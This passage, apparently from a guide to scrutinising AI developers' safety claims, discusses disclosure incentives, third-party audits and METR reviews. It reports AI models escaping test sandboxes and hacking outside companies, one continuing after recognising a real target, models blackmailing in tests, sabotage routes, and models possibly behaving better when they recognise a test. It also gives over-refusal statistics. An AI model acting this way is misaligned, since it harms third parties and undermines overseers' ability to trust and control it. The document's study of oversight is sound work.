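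A developer with several audiences may also disclose only part of the range of its results. Smith describes Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, in which very good news can provoke an outsider into harming the firm, so in some cases the firm discloses only moderate results. A developer might likewise publish capabilities strong enough to attract customers but not those strong enough to bring in a regulator. Readers therefore can't safely assume that a developer always exaggerates its model's abilities or always plays them down.

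One benefit of competition is that rivals have reason to expose each other's faults. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that a decision-maker who hears from competing interested parties will learn all the relevant facts. They found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision-maker may not need the competition. If the decision-maker is poorly informed or unsophisticated, competition does not guarantee that the facts come out, though it can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

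Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of the condition is that, whatever the truth is, somebody who can prove it must want it known. AI developers meet this condition for some faults and not for others. If one company's model is unusually easy to misuse, its competitors would like customers to know. But if every company's model has the same weakness, or all the companies depend on the same careless contractor, none of them gains by announcing it. Competition is therefore least likely to expose faults that affect the whole industry. Even when a competitor wants to expose a fault, it can rarely prove anything that depends on another company's internal records.

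### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some developers allow themselves to relax their safeguards because of what other developers do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy requires board approval when a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other companies' models make the added risk small.

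The argument behind these clauses is that relaxing your safeguards can add little risk when a rival's model already helps attackers. Suppose an attacker tries both of the models on the market. The rival's model helps attackers 90% of the time, and yours helps 5% of the time with strong safeguards or 30% with weaker ones. If the two succeed or fail independently, the attacker gets help from at least one of them 90.5% of the time when your safeguards are strong and 93% when they are weak, so relaxing them adds only 2.5 percentage points.

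But suppose you were wrong about the rival, and its model also helps only 5% of the time. The attacker's chance is then just under 10% if you keep your strong safeguards and 33.5% if you relax them, so the same decision adds almost 24 points. Whether it is safe depends on how often the rival's model helps, which you may know only from the rival's system card.

This creates an exception to the advice that a buyer should usually assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. A developer that assumes the worst about a competitor's safeguards gives itself permission to weaken its own. If two developers publish vague accounts and each takes the other's vagueness as evidence of poor protection, both can relax their safeguards even if neither was careless to begin with. For this purpose, a missing disclosure should count as no evidence. A reviewer should ask what positive evidence the developer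 has about its rival, how recent it is and whether anyone tested the rival's released product.

### The disclosures of July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, four developers admitted within two months that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Their admissions are a rare chance to compare the theory with what companies do when they all have similar bad news.

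OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI may have had little choice but to disclose this. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity.

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems during testing. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it examined. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30 and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

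Meta admitted on August 5 that one of its AI models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Mann's report in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, had broken the news, according to Fortune (2026). It relied on people familiar with the matter, who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. NPR's Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement very brief and vague.

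Google was the last to disclose. On September 18 it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). According to Willison (2026), Google had known since July, so it kept quiet for at least seven weeks. By then OpenAI had also revealed an earlier intrusion, in May, into the software-packaging service RubyGems (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*), which means its July announcement was incomplete too.

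OpenAI disclosed its incident first and Google last, roughly the reverse of what the simple model of unravelling predicts, in which the developer with the mildest incident speaks first. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that OpenAI's agent had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, while the incidents at Anthropic and Meta began with configuration errors. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it recognised that it had entered a real company's systems. The likelihood that someone else would reveal the news seems to have mattered more to the order of disclosure than how bad the incident was.

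Dye's model fits better, because Anthropic did not know about its incidents until it searched its records, although some of the evidence had been there since April. OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's appeal gave every other developer a reason to look, and Anthropic had shown that the search could take two days. As the weeks passed, it became less plausible that a large developer had not looked. A developer that had searched and found nothing would have had good news to publish. By late August, a reader could reasonably have suspected that a silent developer had either avoided looking or found something. That suspicion would have been right about Google, but no reader could have confirmed it from the silence alone.

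Anthropic's decision is the hardest to explain with these models, since none of the organisations it had reached had detected the intrusions. The company may have wanted a reputation for openness, or may have thought it ought to tell people. It also had reason to expect a leak, because people outside the company knew. The tests involved Irregular, an outside testing company that works with all four developers, and Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, three days before it published. If exposure by the press would harm a developer three times as much as its own announcement, the developer can expect less harm from announcing when the chance of a leak exceeds one in three.

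Disclosing later also had an advantage, because a company could compare itself with others that had already disclosed. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) described the breach as similar to those already reported. Anthropic ended its post by listing how its incidents differed from OpenAI's: it had found them itself, its models had used an open path, the cause was closer to an operational failure than to a misaligned model, and its newest model had stopped.

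Some of that comparison is factual, and Reuters drew the same distinction about how the models got out. The rest is a competitor's judgment, and Anthropic supplies evidence against it in the same post. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. The newest model had scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company before it stopped. Anthropic also warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. A reader can use the facts, but any ranking of the developers should come from someone without a stake in it.

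Google explained its silence by telling the Journal that the intrusions had caused the companies no harm and that it did not consider them misalignment, because the model had stopped by itself. These reasons are not absurd, but Google applied them to its own case after it knew the facts. Anthropic disclosed an incident in which its model had also stopped by itself. When each company decides which failures count, the number it reports is a poor measure of how many it had.

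Freedman and Hadfield argue that if the companies had chosen not to disclose the incidents, no independent institution would have discovered them or required their disclosure. They wrote before the Google story, which journalists uncovered, but journalists depend on someone talking to them. The article supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would license outside verifiers, which is another interest to allow for. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. In terms of the models, testing standards would make a developer more likely to have evidence, and disclosure obligations would remove its choice about whether to share it.

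### When competitors tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on August 27. They tested through interfaces open to any software developer, and each relaxed some external filters so that the other's tests could run. They exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

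Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In the largest experiment, one AI system invented difficult situations and played the user, and another scored how the tested model behaved. The scores were based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

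Some of the results favoured Anthropic's competitor, OpenAI. Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be, overall, at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models. They were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. In a modified version of a test that tempts a model to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Refusals of harmless requests were rare, occurring in about 4% of a set of extreme scenarios for o3 and less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a test of hidden sabotage, Anthropic's models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, although most of the difference probably came from how the test software handled OpenAI's models.

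OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and compared them with the same four OpenAI models. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI acknowledged that this showed some awareness of uncertainty, but complained that it made the models less useful. Its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. OpenAI sells the models that refuse less, so it has an interest in how readers weigh refusals against made-up answers.

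Each company could see less than an internal tester would:

- Anthropic could not use tests that need the model's private reasoning. OpenAI, by contrast, quoted passages of Claude's reasoning in its report.
- Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's software best supported.
- Anthropic had built its software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly for that reason.
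- Neither company tested the other's finished products, which may have extra instructions and filters.

The scorer in Anthropic's experiments was itself a Claude model. Bowman and colleagues hid the tested model's name from it, but the name sometimes appeared in the tested model's own output. Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against precise comparisons between their models. Customers also learned little from the exercise about what they would soon be using, because OpenAI released GPT-5 after the testing period and before the reports came out.

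No second exchange of this kind seems to have followed. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and depend on knowing unfamiliar models well. They thought publishing the test materials could reach more developers and outside evaluators.

### Rivals as reviewers

The exercise shows why a competitor can be a useful reviewer. Its staff build similar systems, know where they tend to fail and already have tests that few outsiders have the resources to develop. OpenAI reported that some of Anthropic's tests covered areas outside its own research agenda, such as whistleblowing.

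A rival has a commercial motive to look hard, but that motive also affects what it looks for. A competitor will prefer tests on which its own models do well, perhaps without noticing. It may also describe the same behaviour as caution in its own model and as unhelpfulness in another company's. Running every test on both companies' models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, makes these biases easier to spot. It would help more if both companies agreed on the tests before anyone saw the results.

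The opposite danger is that the reviewers go easy on each other. Suppose publishing a damaging finding would win the reviewer $30 million of business once, but the rival would respond with hostile reviews that cost the reviewer $10 million a quarter. Publishing is profitable only if the hostility lasts less than three quarters, so in a permanent arrangement both companies would do better to be gentle. Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly critical of each other in a single exercise on models that were already public, which gives little reason to expect the same frankness about an unreleased model in the tenth round of a regular scheme.

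Competition law also limits how developers can cooperate. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has similar rules. Two developers that test each other's public models and publish what they find probably face little legal risk. The risk would be greater if they exchanged release dates, prices or plans for computing power, because competitors can use this information to coordinate. An agreement to delay new models is riskier still, because it directly restricts what the companies offer.

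Good intentions may not protect developers who agree among themselves to slow down for the sake of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable and held the ban unlawful. The developers would be making a somewhat similar argument, and they would be much safer legally with a law or an official exemption behind them.

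Competitors are well placed to suggest tests, criticise methods and examine public models, but badly placed to judge confidential evidence or decide whether a company has met its obligations. Developers should leave those last two tasks to someone who doesn't sell a competing product.

### Assurance between rivals

Hindustan Times reports that after the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industrywide slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and others endorsed the idea. Any such plan has to solve a problem of trust, because a developer that slows down while its rivals carry on loses ground without making anyone much safer.

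Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to a developer, slowing down alone is worth −4, and carrying on is worth 1 whatever its rival does. The developer should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to do the same. If the rival merely promises to slow down, the developer might put that likelihood at 50%. A third party that has inspected the rival could raise the estimate to 80% or 90%, enough to change the developer's decision, without revealing anything else about the rival's work.

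The developers, preferably with a government's approval, would first agree on the exact, narrow question the third party must answer, such as whether any of them has started a training run above a certain size since a certain date. Each would give the third party access under a separate confidentiality agreement. The third party would then tell them all simultaneously whether each had complied, but nothing else, including the size of the runs, the methods or the results.

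Even short answers can reveal secrets if there are enough of them. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities, so a company that could keep asking about different sizes of training run would soon know its rival's plans quite precisely. The developers should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them.

Averages would not hide much either. The US competition authorities' guidance for health care, withdrawn in 2023, treated some surveys of competitors as safe. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five firms had to contribute to each figure, none of them with more than a quarter of the weight. There are so few leading AI developers that each could remove its own number from an average and make a good guess at the others. Data more than three months old would also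 be of little use to a company deciding whether to pause this week.

The third party will also sometimes be unable to tell whether a developer has kept its promise to slow down, perhaps because the developer has refused access to a data centre. If the other developers treat "could not determine" as reassurance, every developer has a reason to obstruct inspections. The agreement should say beforehand that such a finding releases the others from their promise to slow down.

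## Deciding who should check a claim, and how deeply

A single risk report can contain claims about virology, computer security, company procedure and the inner workings of a neural network, and nobody is qualified to check all of them. Whoever commissions a review has to divide the claims among several checkers and decide how much work each claim deserves.

### From the claim to the checker

It is safer to start with the claim than with the available reviewers and what they know how to test. The first step is to ask what harm would follow if the claim were false, and the next is to work out what a checker would have to see. Only then should the question be who has the skill and any security clearance needed to examine it.

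Suppose a regulator had wanted to check, early in 2026, that Anthropic's bioweapon filters covered everyone who used its models. The possible harm was severe enough to justify an expensive check. The check required listing every route by which people reached the models and comparing that list with records of where the filters were running, which a systems auditor could have done without knowing any biology. A biologist hired to study the filters' accuracy would have had no reason to notice that they were off for contractors.

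The auditor's access also has to match the breadth of the claim. Brundage and colleagues warn against *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor may test the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or the developer may loosen a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when an agent chains many harmless-looking steps. The company may also guard its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards. Access to one model is enough to check a claim that it refused 98% of a set of requests, but an auditor needs access to the whole company to check a claim that its models pose little risk.

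How deeply to check a claim depends on what the check is worth, which is roughly *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance the claim is false, *d* is the chance the check would reveal that, and *L* is the loss someone could then avoid. None of these is easy to estimate, but the formula explains why two readers of the same claim can reasonably want different checks.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several members of the group work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so they know the work well and stand to gain from demand for it. The group describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and its dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

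| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its normal interface, with visible reasoning and filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
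| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including weights and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The differences are easiest to see with a single claim. Suppose a developer has promised its rivals not to start any training run above a certain size, and an auditor has to say whether the developer has kept that promise.

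At **AAL-1**, the auditor would have the company's written statement about its training but no way to test it. Auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests and obvious gaps between policies and documents. They will probably miss abilities that take skill to bring out, and they can't detect deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

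At **AAL-2**, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, interview staff about how the company really makes decisions, and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, and support a conclusion such as "the company followed its release procedure for this model." But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. For example, they would miss a training run that the company had left out of its records.

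An auditor at **AAL-3** could say that no undisclosed run exceeded the limit, because everything the company does is in scope and auditors continuously monitor its use of computing power. To fool them, someone would have to corrupt the monitoring, collude with several other parties or tamper with the hardware supply chain. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on this assurance when the stakes are very high.

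**AAL-4** is meant for that party. Several independently chosen teams inspect the company, the hardware provides cryptographic proof of what it is running, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting unaccounted computing power. The remaining risks are a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

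A slowdown agreement between rivals that distrust each other would therefore need at least AAL-3. With the methods that Brundage and colleagues considered feasible in January 2026, an auditor could report that it had found no breach but could not confirm that none had occurred.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best). Auditors can already do it, and it provides some evidence beyond the company's own assessment. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, perhaps those that in the past year have built a system within three months of the state of the art. These companies encounter new risks first, and AAL-2 mainly requires standard methods and better ways to protect secrets. They don't otherwise say which developers need which level.

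The drawback of setting the minimum at AAL-1 is that a company can then advertise that it has passed an audit, even though Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit. A buyer should ask for the audit's level and the list of what the auditors did not examine.

### What the upper levels still need

The hardest problem for an auditor is completeness, or knowing that nothing important is missing. One promising method is *compute accounting*, tracking what a company's chips were used for. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and an auditor wants to account for 90 days of use, or 9 million chip-days. If verified logs account for 95% of them, 450,000 chip-days are left over, enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole period. The auditor can rule out a secret training run that used more than 450,000 chip-days, but not a smaller one. Even perfect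 accounting wouldn't reveal an employee who carried the model's weights out on a USB stick, which is one reason to reward whistleblowers.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the evidence that would reassure an outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement about data without revealing the data, are still too slow for practical use on large models. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small models not in commercial use.

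The auditors also need to know when a finding no longer applies. A *data diode*, a device that lets information flow in only one direction, could send out reports that a data centre is still running the audited model, without letting anyone send commands in. Brundage and colleagues want companies to try such methods in pilot audits now, alongside simpler ones such as background checks on auditors.

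### What the industry means by third-party assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside reviews by purpose instead of depth, into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is the industry's own body, and its report describes what its member companies do or are considering.

In **confirmation**, outsiders check the developer's own work. They can rerun tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine whether the conclusions follow from the results. These methods roughly match the three ways a claim about chemical weapons could go wrong: a misreported result, a weak test and an unsound inference. Each method misses problems that another would reveal. Someone who reviews only a test's design can't see that an employee ran it incorrectly, and someone who reruns a badly designed test may get the same misleading score. Rerunning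 tests is expensive, so the Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

In **robustness** assessments, outsiders choose their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards, so they can find problems that the developer never thought to test for.

**Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or extra staff, for instance to design a test in a specialised field. The Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating claims, and accountants would class it as consulting. When a system card credits an outside organisation, readers should find out whether it checked the developer's work or helped produce it.

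According to the Forum, targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from robustness testing. That is sensible if the developer knows how close its model is, but the estimate usually comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests understate the model's abilities, the developer will choose the lighter check when it needs the heavier one. The Forum leaves the timing and depth of reviews to developers, and its report excludes wider auditing and compliance with regulations. The report is more useful for working out the purpose of a past review than for deciding what a developer ought to accept.

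### Matching claims to checkers

| Claim | Who should lead | What they need to see | Who else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives no serious help with a nuclear or biological weapon | A government institute with cleared specialists | The model without safeguards; test questions and full results | An evaluator skilled at drawing out a model's abilities |
| The model does not deceive its users or sabotage their work | A non-profit evaluator | Several versions of the model, its reasoning and its internals | Academics who study whether the tests are valid |
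| Outsiders cannot steal the model's weights | A security assessor | Networks and access lists, with permission to attack | Accountants who test whether controls worked all year |
| The company followed its safety framework | An accountancy or assurance firm | Decision records, internal objections and staff | An evaluator who understands the test results |
| An incident happened as the company describes | Forensic investigators | Original logs, transcripts and the people involved | The affected organisation; an evaluator for the model's behaviour |

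**Government institutes** can bring classified knowledge that developers may not have, and the Frontier Model Forum considers outsiders particularly helpful in such areas. But according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and most Americans working on plans for outside auditors assume that bureaucracy would make a government auditor too slow. Classified results are also of little use to readers who aren't allowed to see them.

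**Non-profit evaluators** know how models behave and how to find abilities that an ordinary test would miss. They have so far focused much less on how companies make decisions. They also depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. **Academics** are good at asking whether a test measures what it claims to, and Brundage and colleagues see them as a large pool of talent that could help auditors after some extra training. But academics usually publish their findings as papers, which may appear long after a company has decided to release its model.

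**Accountants** have decades of practice in testing controls, sampling records and managing conflicts of interest, though their history also includes the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard. An accountant can establish that a committee received a test result before approving a release, but will usually need help to judge whether the test was any good. Desai, who runs an assurance firm, argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. She points to a joint product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that insures AI risks. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

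Most serious reviews will need several of these groups. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole review, because otherwise each specialist can do a good job while nobody notices problems that fall between their areas.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, separately from the teams they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that AI developers' existing assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Signatories to Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a reason to fill this gap, because they must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage the gravest risks and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. OpenAI has advertised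 for a leader of cybersecurity and technology audit, whose duties include supporting reports to executives, regulators and the board.

Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. Audits of a model measure its dangerous abilities most directly, but they are expensive and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer and can use established methods from computer security. Audits of governance are the cheapest and most durable, but they can be badly misleading on their own. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 when attackers exploited a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

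Because internal auditors work at the company permanently, they can examine sensitive systems without sending data outside it and return months later to check whether anyone fixed a problem. Such a team would have been well placed to discover that contractors' traffic was bypassing the filters. But outsiders have little reason to trust employees who assess their own employer, and an auditor hired from the safety team might end up reviewing controls they designed.

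Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. That would probably improve the work, but it doesn't settle who the work is for. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit not independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. Internal audit can give directors good grounds for confidence and save an external auditor time, but a regulator or customer still needs the external auditor.

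### How many people, and how fast

Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills to staff a demanding system of outside auditors. Her example is a Massachusetts bill that would require an annual compliance audit and, roughly every four months, an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk.

By a rough calculation, fewer than 40 people could do this work if the rules covered five developers. If each evaluation took five people two months, fifteen evaluations a year would occupy 12 or 13 people full time. If the annual audit were closer to AAL-2 and took ten people six months, five audits would occupy another 25. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage founded to promote such audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, 40 people would cost around $18 million a year, which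 is very little for this industry.

But those 40 people would need the right expertise. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Five developers might each need a reviewer who understands, say, how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Many people with this expertise work for those developers or own shares in them. Existing evaluators are also taking on other work, and Irwin notes that METR was to have six staff embedded in a developer.

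Time is a separate constraint. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A rapid internal review takes six to eight weeks, so one that starts on release day would end 54 to 68 days before the next model comes out. A six-month audit would end after the model had been replaced. The estimate comes from a 2024 source, and releases can be faster. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and two successors by the end of July.

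More auditors would not solve this, because some interviews and tests can't be hurried. It would be better to review each area as often as it changes. Auditors could examine governance once a year, review security after major changes and begin testing each new model before its release. They could then reuse what they already know about the company. An audit report should also name the changes that would make its conclusions out of date.

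### Auditing without an agreed standard

The most basic objection is that auditors have no agreed standard to audit against. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, and Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Two competent auditors could examine the same safeguards and disagree about whether they are adequate, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

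This objection is serious for some audits and weak for others. An auditor doesn't need a theory of acceptable risk to establish that the company tested the model it released, that the filters were on, or that a trial had forty participants. Many gaps in published disclosures are factual questions like these. But an auditor does need a standard to say whether the safeguards are good enough.

One substitute is the developer's own promises. Under a law Illinois passed in July 2026, outside auditors check whether companies keep their promises. This gives auditors something definite to check, but a company that promises little will pass easily. The FRONTIER Act would also have auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough.

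Other people are trying to write the missing standards. AEF-1, from a group of AI evaluators, already covers matters such as access and conflicts of interest, but not how safe a model must be. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate audit. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. Developers know the technology best, but they would be helping to set the tests for their own products.

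Waiting for a finished standard would be a mistake, since auditors learn what to require partly by doing audits. Fixing a standard too early would also cause problems, because developers would train their models and staff to meet it while the risks shifted to areas it didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals stable and letting auditors change the methods.

A good standard won't help if auditors have reason to apply it leniently. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that the US government had certified the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before 2008. Banks that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl expects a market of AI auditors to favour speed and low cost in the same way. His argument is strongest where the developer chooses the auditor and the conclusion is a matter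 of judgment, and weaker where the auditor reports a fact that someone else can check.

### One system card, two readers

Suppose a system card claims that attackers who hide instructions in a document take control of the developer's AI agent in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. A logistics company wants to use the agent to pay invoices. An insurer is thinking of covering 500 companies that use it in similar ways.

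Both think there is a 10% chance that the claim is badly wrong. If it is, each company that uses the agent has a 20% chance of losing $400,000 during the year. The logistics company's expected loss from a false claim is 10% × 20% × $400,000, or $8,000, so it has no reason to pay for even the cheapest audit. It would do better to read any audit that already exists, spend a few days attacking the agent in its own invoicing system, and require a person to approve large payments. Its own test would also show how the agent behaves with the company's software and permissions, which an audit of the developer would miss.

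The insurer's expected loss is 500 times as large, at $4 million. Insurers normally count on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but these customers all depend on one model. If the claim is false, about 100 of them will lose money, and the insurer will owe $40 million.

Suppose an AAL-1 audit would cost $450,000 and have a 20% chance of exposing the false claim, while an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million and have a 50% chance. If the insurer can avoid the losses once it knows about the problem, the AAL-1 audit saves it $800,000 on average and the AAL-2 audit saves $2 million. After audit costs, the insurer saves $1 million with AAL-2, compared with $350,000 with AAL-1. For an insurer with only 100 customers, neither audit would pay for itself, so smaller insurers would have to share one.

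The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports Brundage's view that large companies and insurers could both push developers towards audits. Large companies might require an audit before they use a model for critical work, and insurers might require one before they cover businesses that rely heavily on AI. The example suggests that insurers have the stronger motive, unless a customer is very large or has a lot to lose.

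If the developer makes one major release every 110 days, it would replace the model about three times during a one-year policy, so the insurer should ask for notice of important changes and the right to review its cover after each one. Because AAL-2 offers little protection against a developer that sets out to deceive its auditors, the insurer should also limit its total payout for the failure of any one model, however good the audit looks.

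## Reviewing the developer's argument

A risk report is an argument, so a reviewer can test whether its evidence is sound and whether the conclusion follows from that evidence. This takes much less work than building an independent assessment of the model. METR has published three such reviews of Anthropic's reports, and for each one it had access to material that Anthropic kept from the public.

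METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is about sabotage, in which a model acts on its own, for example by tampering with safety research, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same danger in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is about the danger that a model could speed up dangerous technologies by automating research and development.

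| Review | Subject | Work began | Published | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 20 | October 28 | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | February 11 | March 12 | Agreed |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | March 6 | May 8 | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

### Splitting the argument into claims

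The reviewer starts by restating the report as separate claims, because a report can be mostly sound and still be wrong about a claim its conclusion depends on. For the March review, METR listed fifteen claims. Two were Anthropic's overall conclusions. Four were general claims about the model: that its training was unlikely to have given it dangerous goals, that tests had found none, that it was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that it would find it very hard to carry out an ambitious harmful plan under Anthropic's monitoring. Eight dealt with particular routes to sabotage, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning a later model's training data. The last was that low risk on all eight routes meant low risk overall.

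METR then rates each claim on three questions:

- *Adequacy of information:* does the developer explain its evidence clearly, or leave ambiguities it could easily clear up?
- *Analytical rigour:* does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer only as confident as the evidence allows?
- *Agreement:* does METR believe the claim, given this evidence and any from elsewhere?

The answers can differ for a single claim. On whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals, METR rated the information sufficient, found significant issues in the reasoning and marked its own agreement "uncertain".

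The reviewer also grades each problem. A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A *significant* issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion. A *critical* issue is severe enough that the reviewer disagrees with the conclusion. In October, for example, Anthropic cited the fact that users could easily trick Opus 4 as evidence that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought the two were barely related, but it accepted the claim on other evidence and graded the issue minor. In March, Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without closely studying whether Opus 4.6 recognised them as tests and behaved better as a result, a problem that METR graded significant.

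METR did not grade any problem as "critical" in the three published reviews. The arguments reviewed could still have large gaps, because the grades depend on whether the reviewer believes the conclusion. A large gap is graded "significant" rather than "critical" if the reviewer has other reasons to think the developer is right.

### Asking questions

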